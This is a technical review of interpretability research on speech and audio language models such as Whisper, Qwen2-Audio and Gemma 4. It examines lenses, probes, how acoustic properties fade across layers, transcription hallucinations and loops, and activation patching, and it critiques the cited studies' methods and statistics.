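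The decoder lens reads a layer only through the model's own decoder, and readability can rise and fall there too. Langedijk and colleagues asked Flan-T5, a text model, for the capital of Colombia. From encoder layer 12, the decoder correctly answered Bogotá. From layer 16 it wrote that Colombians are very friendly people, from layer 19 "Buenos Aires", and from the last layer, 24, "bogota" again. Layer 19 can't have lost the question, because the five layers above it received no other input.

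A fixed decoder also breaks a rule set by Xu and colleagues because it has to use whatever state it gets. They require that a reader always be able to ignore the state, which keeps usable information from falling below zero. Without that option, transcripts decoded from some of Whisper-medium's middle layers could score worse than an empty transcript.

### Changed format or unfinished work?

Garbled output could mean that the information is lost, but the main alternative explanation is representational drift. In that case, the middle layers already contain the words, but in a format the decoder can't read. Langedijk and colleagues suggest translating each layer's states into the last layer's format, but they didn't try it.

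In their logic model, the lens fails on a layer that certainly contains the information. The model solves 93 percent of new formulas. Its embedding layer, the one before any processing, has a vector for every symbol of the formula, so it contains the whole problem. Yet the decoder's answers from this layer were right less often than random well-formed ones. For a formula requiring that b be false and that c or a be true, the decoder made b true and also assigned a value to e, which the formula doesn't contain. Wrong output is therefore no evidence about whether a layer contains the answer, and neither is well-formed output, as the test with random noise showed.

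This case shows that a failed readout doesn't mean the information is lost, but it isn't clearly a case of drift. The embedding layer contains the formula, not a solution in an unfamiliar format. Early speech layers may be similar. At layer 5 of Whisper, the states contain enough information to identify "nine", as the spectrogram does, but the model may not yet have computed which word the sounds make up. This is closer to Langedijk and colleagues' other interpretation of the silence, that the information isn't ready for transcription.

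If a readout fails because the word is in a changed format, a simple reader fitted to that layer should find the word. If it fails because the model hasn't recognized the word yet, only a reader that can do much of the recognition itself will succeed.

Several results suggest that the information remains in a different format. In the interleaved models that Sternberg and colleagues studied, trained probes found many spoken words that the logit lens missed. In the lowest layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model, Billa's probe likewise recovers many characters, while the logit lens finds almost no transcript words.

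Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on Whisper's encoder to distinguish categories of spoken terms, such as fruits and clothing. For several pairs of categories, the probes already did well at layers 18 to 21, where the decoder usually produces no text. By the last layer, average accuracy was 85.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The states at these layers must therefore contain something about which term the speaker said, although a category carries much less information than a transcript. These results call for caution because accuracies such as 96.7 and 93.3 percent suggest about 30 test items per pair, and the stated vector length of 768 doesn't match Whisper-large-v3, whose vectors have 1,280 numbers.

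The abrupt change near the top of the encoder also looks like a change of format. In the furniture clip, adding layer 31 turned the output from a loop into a nearly perfect transcript of 27 words. Layer 31 is unlikely to have recognised most of the passage by itself. More likely, the lower layers had already recognised most of it, and layer 31 put the result into a form that the decoder could follow from one word to the next. For the silent layers further down, it is just as plausible that recognition was unfinished.

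A tuned lens for the encoder would be a more direct test. A researcher would train a translator for each layer to approximate the final encoder states, then feed the translator's output to the decoder. The translator works on each position separately, so it couldn't assemble a sentence by itself. If layer 20 then gave good transcripts for new recordings, drift would explain why the original readout failed there.

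Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, fitted similar maps to speech models, but to test whether the layers that best predict human brain activity also best predict upcoming words. They used the encoder of Whisper-large and two sizes of WavLM, a speech model trained to fill in masked stretches of audio. They trimmed a little off the end of about 140,000 audiobook clips and trained a linear map from each layer's last state to the first token of the next word. Deeper layers generally predicted that token slightly better, except in the large WavLM.

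These maps are trained to predict a word that the speaker hasn't said yet, so they don't test whether drift causes the failed readout. A layer could contain every word spoken so far and still do badly at this prediction. The maps also go straight from the layer's state to the vocabulary, without using the model's own output stage, so in practice they are trained probes for prediction.

Even if a tuned lens fails, the information may still be there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a text model perform a task when added to its internal states. Tuned lenses hardly made these vectors more readable, although the vectors could steer the model. In the best case, the share of decoded tokens related to the correct answer rose from 3.4 to 5.3 percent. The failure may come partly from too little training data, since each layer's translator had only about 8,000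 examples, while the original tuned lens used about 65 million tokens. A function vector may also represent the task without representing any particular answer.

### When the probe does the work

Conversely, if a trained probe finds words where a lens doesn't, the probe may have learned to recognise them by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the states of ELMo, a text model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag.

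| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words. The control can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

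This control doesn't work for a probe that predicts the spoken word itself. Giving "nine" the random label 17 and "five" the label 42 only renames the words. A probe that can identify "nine" can learn label 17 just as easily, so its accuracy would be high on both the real and the random labels, and selectivity would be close to zero even if the states represent the words clearly.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in words, also rejects control tasks for its purposes. Its probes are single linear layers without a bias term, and no word appears in both the training and the test data. A character probe can use such a split, but a classifier with one output per word can't, because it never learns to output words missing from its training data. If a character probe spelled "ferry" correctly from new recordings without having been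 trained on that word, it couldn't have memorised it. It might still have learned to recognise letters from sound, so it would be useful to compare it with the same probe trained on the spectrogram or on the states of an untrained model.

Researchers also dispute what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights instead of a trained one. If accuracy depended only on the probe's capacity, changing the model would have made little difference. A trained model may make words easier to tell apart, which would help a probe learn any labels attached to them.

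Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry altogether. To them, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a state that contains the information. A probe q with average penalty H_q(Y | X) on new data guarantees that

I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | X)

so the best probe gives the most accurate estimate, however complex it is. They see no reason to punish memorisation either, since knowing a language involves memorising a great many words.

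Pimentel and colleagues are right about loss. If any probe, however powerful, identifies unpredictable words in new recordings, the layer hasn't lost them. But a powerful enough probe could do the same with the raw waveform, so its success doesn't show that the model has done any of the recognition. Pimentel and colleagues accept that some representations make information easier to extract, and they recommend that future research measure this. A simple probe with a good control is therefore more informative than the most accurate one for telling whether the format has changed or recognition is unfinished.

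### What would establish real loss

A probe's score only sets a minimum for the information in a layer, so a low score can't show that the information is gone. The clearest evidence of loss would be that recordings of different words produce the same states. This can happen in models with discrete speech units. With 500 units, each position can carry at most about 9 bits, so a typical word of six positions can carry about 54. Choosing among 10,000 words takes only 13.3 bits, so any loss would come from how the quantiser assigns the units, not from a lack of capacity. If recordings of "lime" and "line" produced the same unit sequences with the same frequencies, the language model could tell the words apart only from context.

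Continuous encoder states are almost never exactly equal, so the evidence has to be statistical. A researcher could record pairs of words that fit their sentences equally well, such as "nine" and "five" as departure times. If the full model's transcripts distinguish the words better than chance, no encoder layer has lost the distinction completely. If they don't, the researcher can train increasingly powerful readers on each layer's states at all positions. One reader should be a copy of the model's remaining layers and decoder, retrained for that layer.

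If these readers succeeded at layer 19 but stayed at chance at layer 20, however many recordings they trained on, it would be reasonable to conclude that the information was lost between the two layers. Xu and colleagues show that estimates of usable information become less certain as the set of permitted readers becomes more flexible, so a large reader that fails after training on 800 recordings may only need more recordings.

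In a language model, the researcher would have to run the test twice, once on the audio positions alone and once on the audio and text positions together. If the readers fail the first time but succeed the second, the word is gone from the audio positions but still present in the model.

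## Pitch, emotion and speaker identity across the layers

Someone can say "the ferry leaves at nine" as a statement, as a question with rising pitch at the end, in a whisper, or while laughing. An unpunctuated transcript is the same each time, so training a model to transcribe does little to make it preserve these differences. If an audio language model fails to report that the speaker whispered, the encoder may not have passed that information to the language model. The information may also have reached the language model in readable form and become unreadable in a later layer, or stayed readable up to the last layer without affecting the answer.

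Peng and Nuchged (2026) add in *Represented but Ignored* that the model's states may indicate the wrong category, such as a statement when the speaker asked a question. This is corruption, as when "nine" turns into "five". In most of the evidence, "unreadable" means only that a linear probe can no longer predict the property.

### What the encoder passes on

Whisper's encoder keeps a good deal of information about the voice, even though the model was trained to produce text. Glazer and colleagues averaged the encoder states of Whisper-large-v3 over time and trained probes on each layer. Accuracy in identifying the speaker's gender rose from 55.5 percent at layer 0 to 94.6 percent at layer 25. A probe at layer 27 separated clean from noisy recordings with 90.0 percent accuracy, although the "noisy" set also contained recordings that were challenging for other reasons.

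Their accent result is less certain. They report 97.0 percent accuracy for four English accents at layer 22, but in their layer-by-layer results accuracy is 79.0 percent at layer 20 and never exceeds 82.5 percent. The two sets of numbers probably come from different tests. The main text describes 337 test clips, while every per-accent score in the layer-by-layer results is an even percentage, as 50 clips per accent would produce. About 80 percent is the safer figure, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

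Information about speaking style also survives the encoder. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispering. They trained each probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth. The table gives probe accuracy at several depths and, in the last row, how often the model named the right style when asked. Random guessing would score 14 percent.

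| | Whisper-large-v2 | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder layer | 83% | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| After the connector | – | 79% | 81% | – |
| Decoder, first layer | – | 79% | 81% | 57% |
| Decoder, middle | – | 79% | 78% | 80% |
| Decoder, last layer | – | 79% | 74% | 60% |
| Model's own answer | – | 20% | 54% | 23% |

Probe accuracy drops by only 3 or 4 points across the connector in Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, but the connector does change how the states are arranged. States from recordings in different styles are much less similar after the connector than before it, by a standard measure of similarity between sets of states. In Whisper, they are nearly identical by this measure at every layer, even where the probe distinguishes the styles with 83 percent accuracy, so similar states can still differ in a small but reliable way.

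Emotion in Phi-4-Multimodal is the best example of a property about which little information gets past the encoder. Peng and Nuchged probed the model's encoder on several collections of emotional speech. On two acted collections, accuracy reached about 84 percent halfway up the encoder, but the signal weakened before the connector. On VESUS, where speakers say matched sentences in different emotions, accuracy did not exceed 52 percent at any depth, which was worse than with an encoder with random weights. Three models with Whisper-style encoders reached about 70 percent on the same collection. Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder does keep some information about delivery, since a probe placed after its connector could still tell questions from statements 79 percent of the time.

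### What fades inside the language model

Rahul and colleagues ran 4,620 sentences read aloud through the base version of the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B and trained probes at every depth. In the table, R² is the share of variation the probe predicts, and F1 accounts for both missed and false detections. The best value for both is 1.

| Property | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 48 | Simple guess |
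|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (R²) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Loudness (R²) | 5 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Speaker identity (accuracy) | 6 | 99.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Voiced or unvoiced sound (F1) | 7 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Speaker gender (F1) | 8 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| Dialect region (F1) | 10 | 0.25 | Not reported | 0.03 |
| Speech sound, 57 classes (F1) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Start of a word (F1) | 11 | 0.76 | Not reported | 0.47 |

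A linear probe for pitch scored −0.02 at the projected input, slightly worse than always guessing the average. The 40-millisecond chunk of waveform contains the pitch, which is the rate at which a pattern repeats, but the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the samples, and that sum changes with where in the cycle the chunk begins. By layer 4, the model has transformed the input so that a linear probe can read the pitch.

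The exact order of the peaks means little, because many of them are broad. Speaker identity stays close to its best score from layer 3 to layer 8, and voicing from layer 2 to layer 13. The general decline around layers 10 to 12 is clearer. It affects speech sounds as well as voices, so the model isn't simply discarding the voice to keep the words. By layer 24, the score for speech sounds has fallen from 0.65 to 0.13. Individual sounds may no longer be useful once the model has identified the words. Similarly, the model could use a vocal cue in an early layer and then stop representing it.

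For gender, by contrast, the score drops at layer 34 to below 95 percent of its best value but is back at 0.998 by the last layer. The audio was the only informative input, so the states at layer 34 must still have contained the speaker's gender.

*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) reports a very different result: in the last layer of Gemma 4 12B, a gender probe was right only 56.6 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Two differences in method could explain the gap. Peng and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model, while Rahul and colleagues used the base model. They also trained the probe on one collection of recordings and tested it on another, while Rahul and colleagues used a single collection for both. A probe trained on one collection can learn a pattern that identifies gender only under that collection's recording conditions. Separating the two explanations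 would require running the cross-collection test on the base model.

The two studies agree more closely on where the decline begins. Peng and colleagues found that gender, accent, emotion, background scene, pitch and which word was stressed all became harder to read between layers 10 and 25 of Gemma 4 12B. In Qwen2.5-Omni, several of the same properties became harder to read between layers 2 and 11 of the language model, perhaps because its encoder has already done the early processing.

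Billa's probes show a gentler decline in two other connector models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. The table gives R² for pitch in their language models and in Whisper's encoder.

| Layer | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox | Whisper encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The probe score for loudness barely changes, falling from 0.92 to 0.86 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.86 to 0.83 in Ultravox. Ultravox seems to lose most of its readable pitch before the language model starts, since pitch scores 0.67 at Whisper's last encoder layer and only 0.37 at Ultravox's first language-model layer. Its connector may blur the pitch by merging neighbouring encoder vectors, or its fine-tuned encoder may represent pitch less clearly than the original. Billa concludes that the models keep acoustic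 information but largely fail to use it. The probe scores support only the claim that the models keep the information; the evidence that they largely fail to use it comes from erasing the acoustic directions.

Chroma, a speech-generating model that can clone voices, has the most unusual curve in the style experiment. Probe accuracy falls from 85 percent in the encoder to 57 percent where the next probed component begins, rises to 80 percent twelve layers later, and ends at 60 percent. Koduru and colleagues suggest that the model partly reconstructs the style from context. But later layers can't restore lost information, so unless the component has another source of information about the voice, the style was still present and the probe failed to detect it. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe at that point, so a simple change of format is unlikely to explain the drop.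 Averaging over time is a more likely cause, because it hides cues that depend on timing.

### Readable, but missing from the answer

To test pitch, Peng and colleagues joined two utterances by the same speaker, shifted their pitch in opposite directions and asked the model which was higher. In Gemma 4 12B, a probe at layer 4 was right 97.9 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe at layer 2 was right 88.0 percent of the time and the model's answers were right 54.3 percent of the time. In both models, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers on every property tested.

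Pitch becomes harder to read in later layers, which might explain some of the models' failures, but it can't explain all of them. When the researchers lengthened one word in a sentence, a probe on the last layer of one of the two models identified that word 96.2 percent of the time, but the model itself chose the right word only 37.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

The style results also count against fading as the main cause. Style stays equally readable through the whole language model in Qwen2-Audio, yet only 20 percent of the model's answers are right. Qwen2.5-Omni gets 54 percent right even though style becomes less readable. Koduru and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to generate speech, which they think preserves style through the decoder, but their own probes show the opposite. That training may still have taught the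 model to use style, but the two models also differ in their language models, connectors and training data.

They also measured whether each model's description of the tone depended more on the words or on the delivery:

content share = NMI(tone, text) / (NMI(tone, text) + NMI(tone, style))

Normalized mutual information (NMI) is mutual information rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The content share was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. When asked about "Go to hell!", Chroma described the tone as angry for all seven speaking styles, including laughing.

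This measure is biased towards the text, because there are far more sentences than styles. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the shares fell to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02. The order stayed the same, but Chroma now appears to depend more on delivery than on words. Their description of it as content-driven therefore depends on how they count content.

For gender, the gap between probe and answer is much smaller. Glazer and colleagues got 94.6 percent from their probe and 87.8 percent from asking Qwen2-Audio, and they conclude that the model contains more information than its answers show. But they probed Whisper's original encoder, not Qwen2-Audio's retrained copy. The probe score also comes from the best of many layers.

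### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave three models a recording and a prompt ending in a phrase such as "The speaker's gender is". They applied the logit lens at the word "is", where the model is about to answer, and scored each layer by the share of recordings for which the correct label ranked above the other possible labels. They tested gender, language, emotion and animal sounds, with 500 recordings for each.

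The score generally rose with depth when the model answered correctly, but peaked at some layer and then dropped sharply when it answered wrongly. Yang and colleagues conclude that later layers damage information that earlier ones had encoded well.

Part of this contrast follows from the score's definition, which requires it to be 100 percent at the last layer for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With five emotions to choose from, a middle layer that contained no information about emotion would still score about 20 percent on the wrongly answered recordings, before the score fell to 0 at the last layer. Only a peak well above 20 percent is evidence that the model had been close to the right answer.

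They also calculated a *critical layer* for each property, which is the average layer number weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds chance. It was around layers 24 to 26 for gender and 29 to 31 for emotion. The models tended to be more accurate on properties with earlier critical layers. The correlation was −0.75 for DeSTA2, but for the two Qwen models it was statistically significant only after the researchers left out gender. Each correlation is based on just four properties, tested with three prompt formats. An easy property could have both an early critical layer and high accuracy without one causing the other.

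In another test, the researchers prevented the final word of the prompt from attending to the audio. The scores usually fell, even though the earlier words, including "gender", could still attend to it. The models therefore seem to get much of the information directly from the audio positions just before they answer.

The improvement method builds on the apparent loss in later layers. The researchers used 100 recordings to find the layer l with the highest score among wrong answers. For new recordings, they then added that layer's state to the state five layers later:

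h(l+5) ← h(l+5) + λ · h(l)

They tested this on animal sound recognition, DeSTA2's weakest property, and accuracy rose by 16.3 percent relative to the original. DeSTA2 averaged 18.7 percent on this task across the three prompt formats, so the gain is probably about 3 percentage points, or 12 of the 400 test recordings. They also chose the best value of λ on those same recordings. But adding states from the chosen layer beat adding states from random layers over a wide range of λ, which is better evidence that the chosen layer contains something useful.

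### Ignored information or a misunderstood question?

A probe has an easier task than the model because it learns from labelled examples, while the model has to work out from a written question what to listen for. In the pitch test, the researchers also told the probe where each utterance began and ended, averaged the states within each one and gave it the difference between the averages. The probe's success shows that both pitches can be read from the states, but the model may never have compared them. *SonicBench* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that probes on the encoders of eight models did better than the models' own answers, but that both probes and models struggled to compare two parts of a recording. Peng and colleagues warn that the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers doesn't prove that the model left information unused.

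The model may also detect the right quality in a voice but describe it in the wrong words. Qwen2.5-Omni called a sad reading of a weather forecast "sleepy", which is a reasonable description of slow, quiet speech but counts as an error. None of the three models recognised more than 6 percent of the readings in a confused tone, which suggests a problem with that label. Vocabulary can't explain every error, though. Qwen2-Audio identified only 1 percent of the whispered clips, even though the prompt included "whispering" as an example, while Qwen2.5-Omni identified 94 percent.

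Another problem is that Koduru and colleagues sorted the replies by keyword, although the prompt asked what the person was saying as well as how they said it. A reply that quotes "Happy reading!" contains the word "happy" whatever tone the model describes. Sentences of this kind received the same label in every style from all three models, so some of the apparent dependence on content may come from the keyword search.

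*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports that some models have a strong tendency to answer "neutral" when asked about emotion, even for recordings that contain no words. This tendency lowers accuracy no matter how much information about the voice the model's states contain.

Peng and Nuchged tested whether models understand the question by writing the answer into the prompt. They compared three conditions: the transcript alone, the audio, and the transcript with a written note describing the delivery. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the audio provides:

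recovery = (audio − transcript alone) / (transcript with note − transcript alone)

They asked each question in several wordings and took the majority answer, so one confusing phrase can't explain a low score. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every clip unless the note was present, which gives a recovery of 0 percent. A probe on one of its late layers separated questions from statements perfectly. The model could use the answer options and the information was readable in that layer, so this is a strong case of ignored information.

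The paper classifies seven of eleven combinations of model and task as underuse, but the evidence for some is weaker. Three other models recovered 30 to 36 percent on the same task. Probes on their late layers extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of a possible 1, and for Audio Flamingo 3 the margin of error includes zero. These models may answer poorly because the intonation is hard to read in the first place. The written note also tests only whether a model understands the word "question", not whether it knows that rising pitch signals one.

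Retraining is another way to distinguish between the explanations. Peng and colleagues added small sets of trainable weights to the layers where properties had become harder to read, and trained them on about 104,000 questions about sound. Accuracy on questions about relations within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, rose from 35.4 to 66.2 percent in Gemma 4 12B and from 34.0 to 78.4 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni. Across eleven probed tasks, answer accuracy rose by about 27 points in both models, while probe accuracy at the last layer rose by only 7 and 11 points.

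The researchers replaced each recording with a synthetic voice reading its transcript, to check that the models had not just become better at guessing from the words. Before training, Gemma 4 12B scored 2.5 points higher on these questions with the original recordings than with the synthetic voice. After training, it scored 29.6 points higher, so most of the improvement came from the sound.

In Gemma 4 12B, using the new weights only at the audio positions preserved 57 to 76 percent of the gain, depending on the type of question, while using them only at the text positions preserved 22 to 33 percent. If the models had mainly learned to understand the questions, the text positions should have mattered more. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the audio positions alone preserved 68 percent of the gain for properties such as gender and emotion, but only a third for relations within a recording. The original states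 may have contained the cues in a form that a trained probe could read but the model's later layers could not.

Some of the improvement may still come from practice with the question formats, since the training items used the same formats as 34 of the evaluation tasks. On seven emotion and sarcasm tasks whose formats did not appear in training, accuracy rose by 4.3 points for Qwen2.5-Omni but fell by 4.1 points for Gemma 4 12B.

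## Loops, hallucinations and substituted words in ordinary transcription

Whisper also invents text and gets stuck in loops when its full encoder is used. These errors resemble what the decoder writes from the states of earlier encoder layers, but the resemblance doesn't explain them, because in ordinary transcription the decoder never receives the states of layer 28 or 30. A loop at a middle layer also doesn't reliably predict a loop in the final transcript, since the loops that Glazer and colleagues found below the top of the encoder disappeared in its last two layers.

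### Text from recordings without speech

A recording without speech should produce an empty transcript. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper-large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the background sound of an empty room. The model produced words for 61.9 percent of them and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. It also produced words for 97.0 percent of 600 music clips and 89.9 percent of 1,168 clips of other sounds without voices. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, the figure was 99.9 percent, but Zolkepli had built this collection from recordings on which the same model had failed, so a rate near 100 percent was guaranteed.

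Hallucination rates for the same model and the same sounds vary with the definition of a hallucination. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76 percent for Whisper large-v3, while *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 96 percent. Whisper computes a probability that a segment contains no speech, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discard the transcript if this exceeds 0.6. Aparin and colleagues treat a clip as rejected only if the average log-probability of the written tokens is also below −1, so they reject fewer clips and count more as hallucinations.

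Much of the invented text consists of stock phrases such as "thank you for watching". In Zolkepli's voice-free recordings, 53.6 percent of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of known hallucinations. Loops were much rarer, and only 0.8 percent of outputs contained a run of six or more identical tokens.

Loops are also rare in difficult speech. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had annotators listen to 3,611 short clips from earnings calls and mark any text that had no phonetic counterpart in the audio. Whisper-large-v3 hallucinated in 23.8 percent of the clips and looped in 0.5 percent, or 18 clips. Everyday rates should be lower, because the researchers chose clips on which seven speech recognisers disagreed. The annotators also distinguished loops of words the speaker had said from loops of invented words, which matters for the "They worry me" loop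 from Whisper's layer 30.

### Loops when part of the sound is missing

Damaged speech produces many more loops than silence does. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) took about 26,470 recordings of people in the United States reading prompted sentences and blanked out 30 percent of each recording in several chunks. They then sorted each model's inserted words by type.

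| Model | Route from sound to text | Inserted words | Share from loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | CTC classifier, no text decoder | Not reported | Under 2% |
| Whisper-small | Decoder with cross-attention | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Decoder with cross-attention | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Language model, low audio compression | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Language model, medium compression | 4,552 | 30% |
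| Granite-Speech 2B and 8B | Language model, high compression | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49–57% |

The CTC classifier wav2vec2 doesn't use its own output as input, and it hardly ever loops. This supports the view that loops come from decoders that do use their own output. But Qwen3 has such a decoder and also loops very little, so the decoder alone doesn't explain the loops.

Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen3 and Granite to audio compression. Granite's connector condenses each stretch of encoder output into a few vectors, which may make it harder for the language model to track its position in the sentence. But the models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data, and Whisper-small, which has no such connector, loops the most. Isolating the effect of compression would require training one model several times with connectors of different sizes.

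The number of inserted words is a poor measure of how many recordings looped. Loops account for about 44,500 of Whisper-small's insertions. Whisper could write at most 440 tokens per recording, so about 100 transcripts that looped to the limit, or 0.4 percent of the recordings, could have produced them all. The language-model systems could write at most 256 tokens, which shortens their loops but can't explain a 38-fold difference between Whisper-small and Qwen3.

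The same problem affects a finding about accents. On undamaged recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 had a higher word error rate than Whisper-small, 19.0 percent compared with 17.6 percent. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference to hallucination. Loops contributed 213 inserted words across 511 recordings, and a single looping transcript could contain that many. The 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from 9.5 to 43.5 percent.

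### Stopping a loop through cross-attention

To find out which part of the decoder sustains a loop, Glazer and colleagues collected 102 Japanese and English recordings on which Whisper-large-v3 tends to loop. They then used *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They saved the output of one decoder component while the model transcribed a clean recording that didn't cause a loop, then inserted it at the same place while the model transcribed a loop-prone recording. They repeated this for the cross-attention, self-attention and feed-forward steps in each of the 32 decoder layers. In a second version, they set the component's output to zero instead.

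Only cross-attention made a measurable difference. Patching it in layer 23 stopped 76 percent of the loops, and patching it in layer 18 stopped another 13 percent. In tests of single attention heads, head 13, one of the 20 cross-attention heads in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1 percent.

The 13 percent for layer 18 covers only the loops that layer 23 had failed to stop, so it does not conflict with the higher figure for a single head in layer 18. Layer 18 may also stop most of the loops that layer 23 stops. If head 13 fixed 78 percent of the recordings, layer 23 fixed 76 percent, and together they fixed 89 percent, then about 65 percent could be fixed by either intervention alone.

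This reading still has a problem, because 78.1 percent of 102 isn't a whole number of recordings. Seventy-nine recordings would be 77.5 percent, and 80 would be 78.4 percent. The head's figure may describe a smaller set of recordings, or the average drop in repeated words. If so, it can't be combined with the layer figures.

The large overlap could also mean that a loop depends on several components at once, so that disturbing any of them breaks it. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the failure is highly localised, but their experiment shows where a loop is easy to interrupt, which may not be where it starts. They also chose the best layers and head on the same 102 recordings they used to measure the effect. Stopping a loop doesn't guarantee a good transcript, because states from another recording could make the decoder stop early. Checking this would require word error rates for the patched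 transcripts.

The lack of an effect from self-attention is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing one layer would change little if many layers help to copy the last phrase. Glazer and colleagues' own measurements suggest that self-attention is involved. During a loop, the output of cross-attention in layer 18 was large at first and then shrank, while the output of self-attention rose and stayed high. The researchers suggest that the decoder first loses its link to the audio and then continues from its own text. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes a similar pattern in text language models, where attention during a loop concentrates on a short stretch of the model's own recent output.

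Another theory holds that each repetition pulls the decoder's state closer to a fixed point, until the state no longer encodes how many copies the model has produced. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) tested this on text-to-speech models that miscount repeated words. For each pair of successive repetitions, it measured the largest factor by which the step from one to the next can stretch a small difference between states. A factor below 1 would mean that such differences shrink in every direction, but in five models the values ranged from 21 to 348. A linear probe could also predict the requested number of repetitions from late layers, though imprecisely (R² of 0.48), while the speech contained the wrong number. A model can evidently keep information about the count and fail to use it, although differences could still shrink in some directions, and a recogniser may behave differently from a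 speech generator.

### "White rice" for "white lice"

Glazer and colleagues also looked for the part of each model responsible when it wrote the likelier word in their "white lice" sentences. They mixed one component's normal output with its output for white noise,

patched output = (1 − α) · output for the sentence + α · output for white noise

and checked whether the spoken word came back.

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
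|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | 153 | 251 |
| Restored by patching any part | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored by patching the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Restored by patching the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

It is surprising that noise in the encoder should improve a transcript. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder itself carries expectations about which word fits the context, and that noise weakens them. But a word counts as restored if patching any one of many parts brings it back. Whisper's encoder has 32 attention steps and 32 feed-forward steps, which gives 64 tries per word before anyone tests individual heads. If each try had an independent 3 percent chance of turning "rice" into "lice", the chance of at least one success would be

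1 − 0.97⁶⁴ ≈ 0.86

which is almost exactly the reported rate. Real tries aren't independent, so this doesn't show that the result is due to chance. It does show that a rate of 85 percent is compatible with very small effects from each part. "Rice" and "lice" are probably close competitors in these sentences, and any disturbance could tip the balance.

If the first row of restored words counts words restored by either route, patching the encoder and patching the decoder each restored the same 120 of Whisper's 136 words. This overlap also suggests that the bias does not come mainly from one half of the model, because such a bias should respond mainly to changes in that half.

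Even a real effect in the encoder could have another cause. The decoder prefers "rice" because of the surrounding words, which it recognises from the encoder's output. Noise in the encoder could make those words harder to recognise and so give the decoder less reason to expect "rice". To separate the two explanations, a researcher could patch only the positions over "lice" in one run and only the positions over the other words in another. As a further control, the researcher could apply the same patches to sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly and count how often a correct word becomes a wrong one.

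The experiment does suggest that the model had often kept the sound of the right word. White noise contains no information about "lice", and the context makes the word less likely, so the evidence that brought it back must have come from the unpatched parts of the same run. These errors therefore look more like cases where other evidence outweighed the sound than cases where the model lost it.

### Detecting bad transcripts

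A probe on the decoder can flag some bad transcripts without access to the correct text. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the decoder's state at the final token, where it ends the transcript, to separate error-free transcripts from those with the highest word error rates. For Whisper, accuracy peaked at about 93 percent at layer 22 on audiobooks and 88 percent on Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70 and 84 percent.

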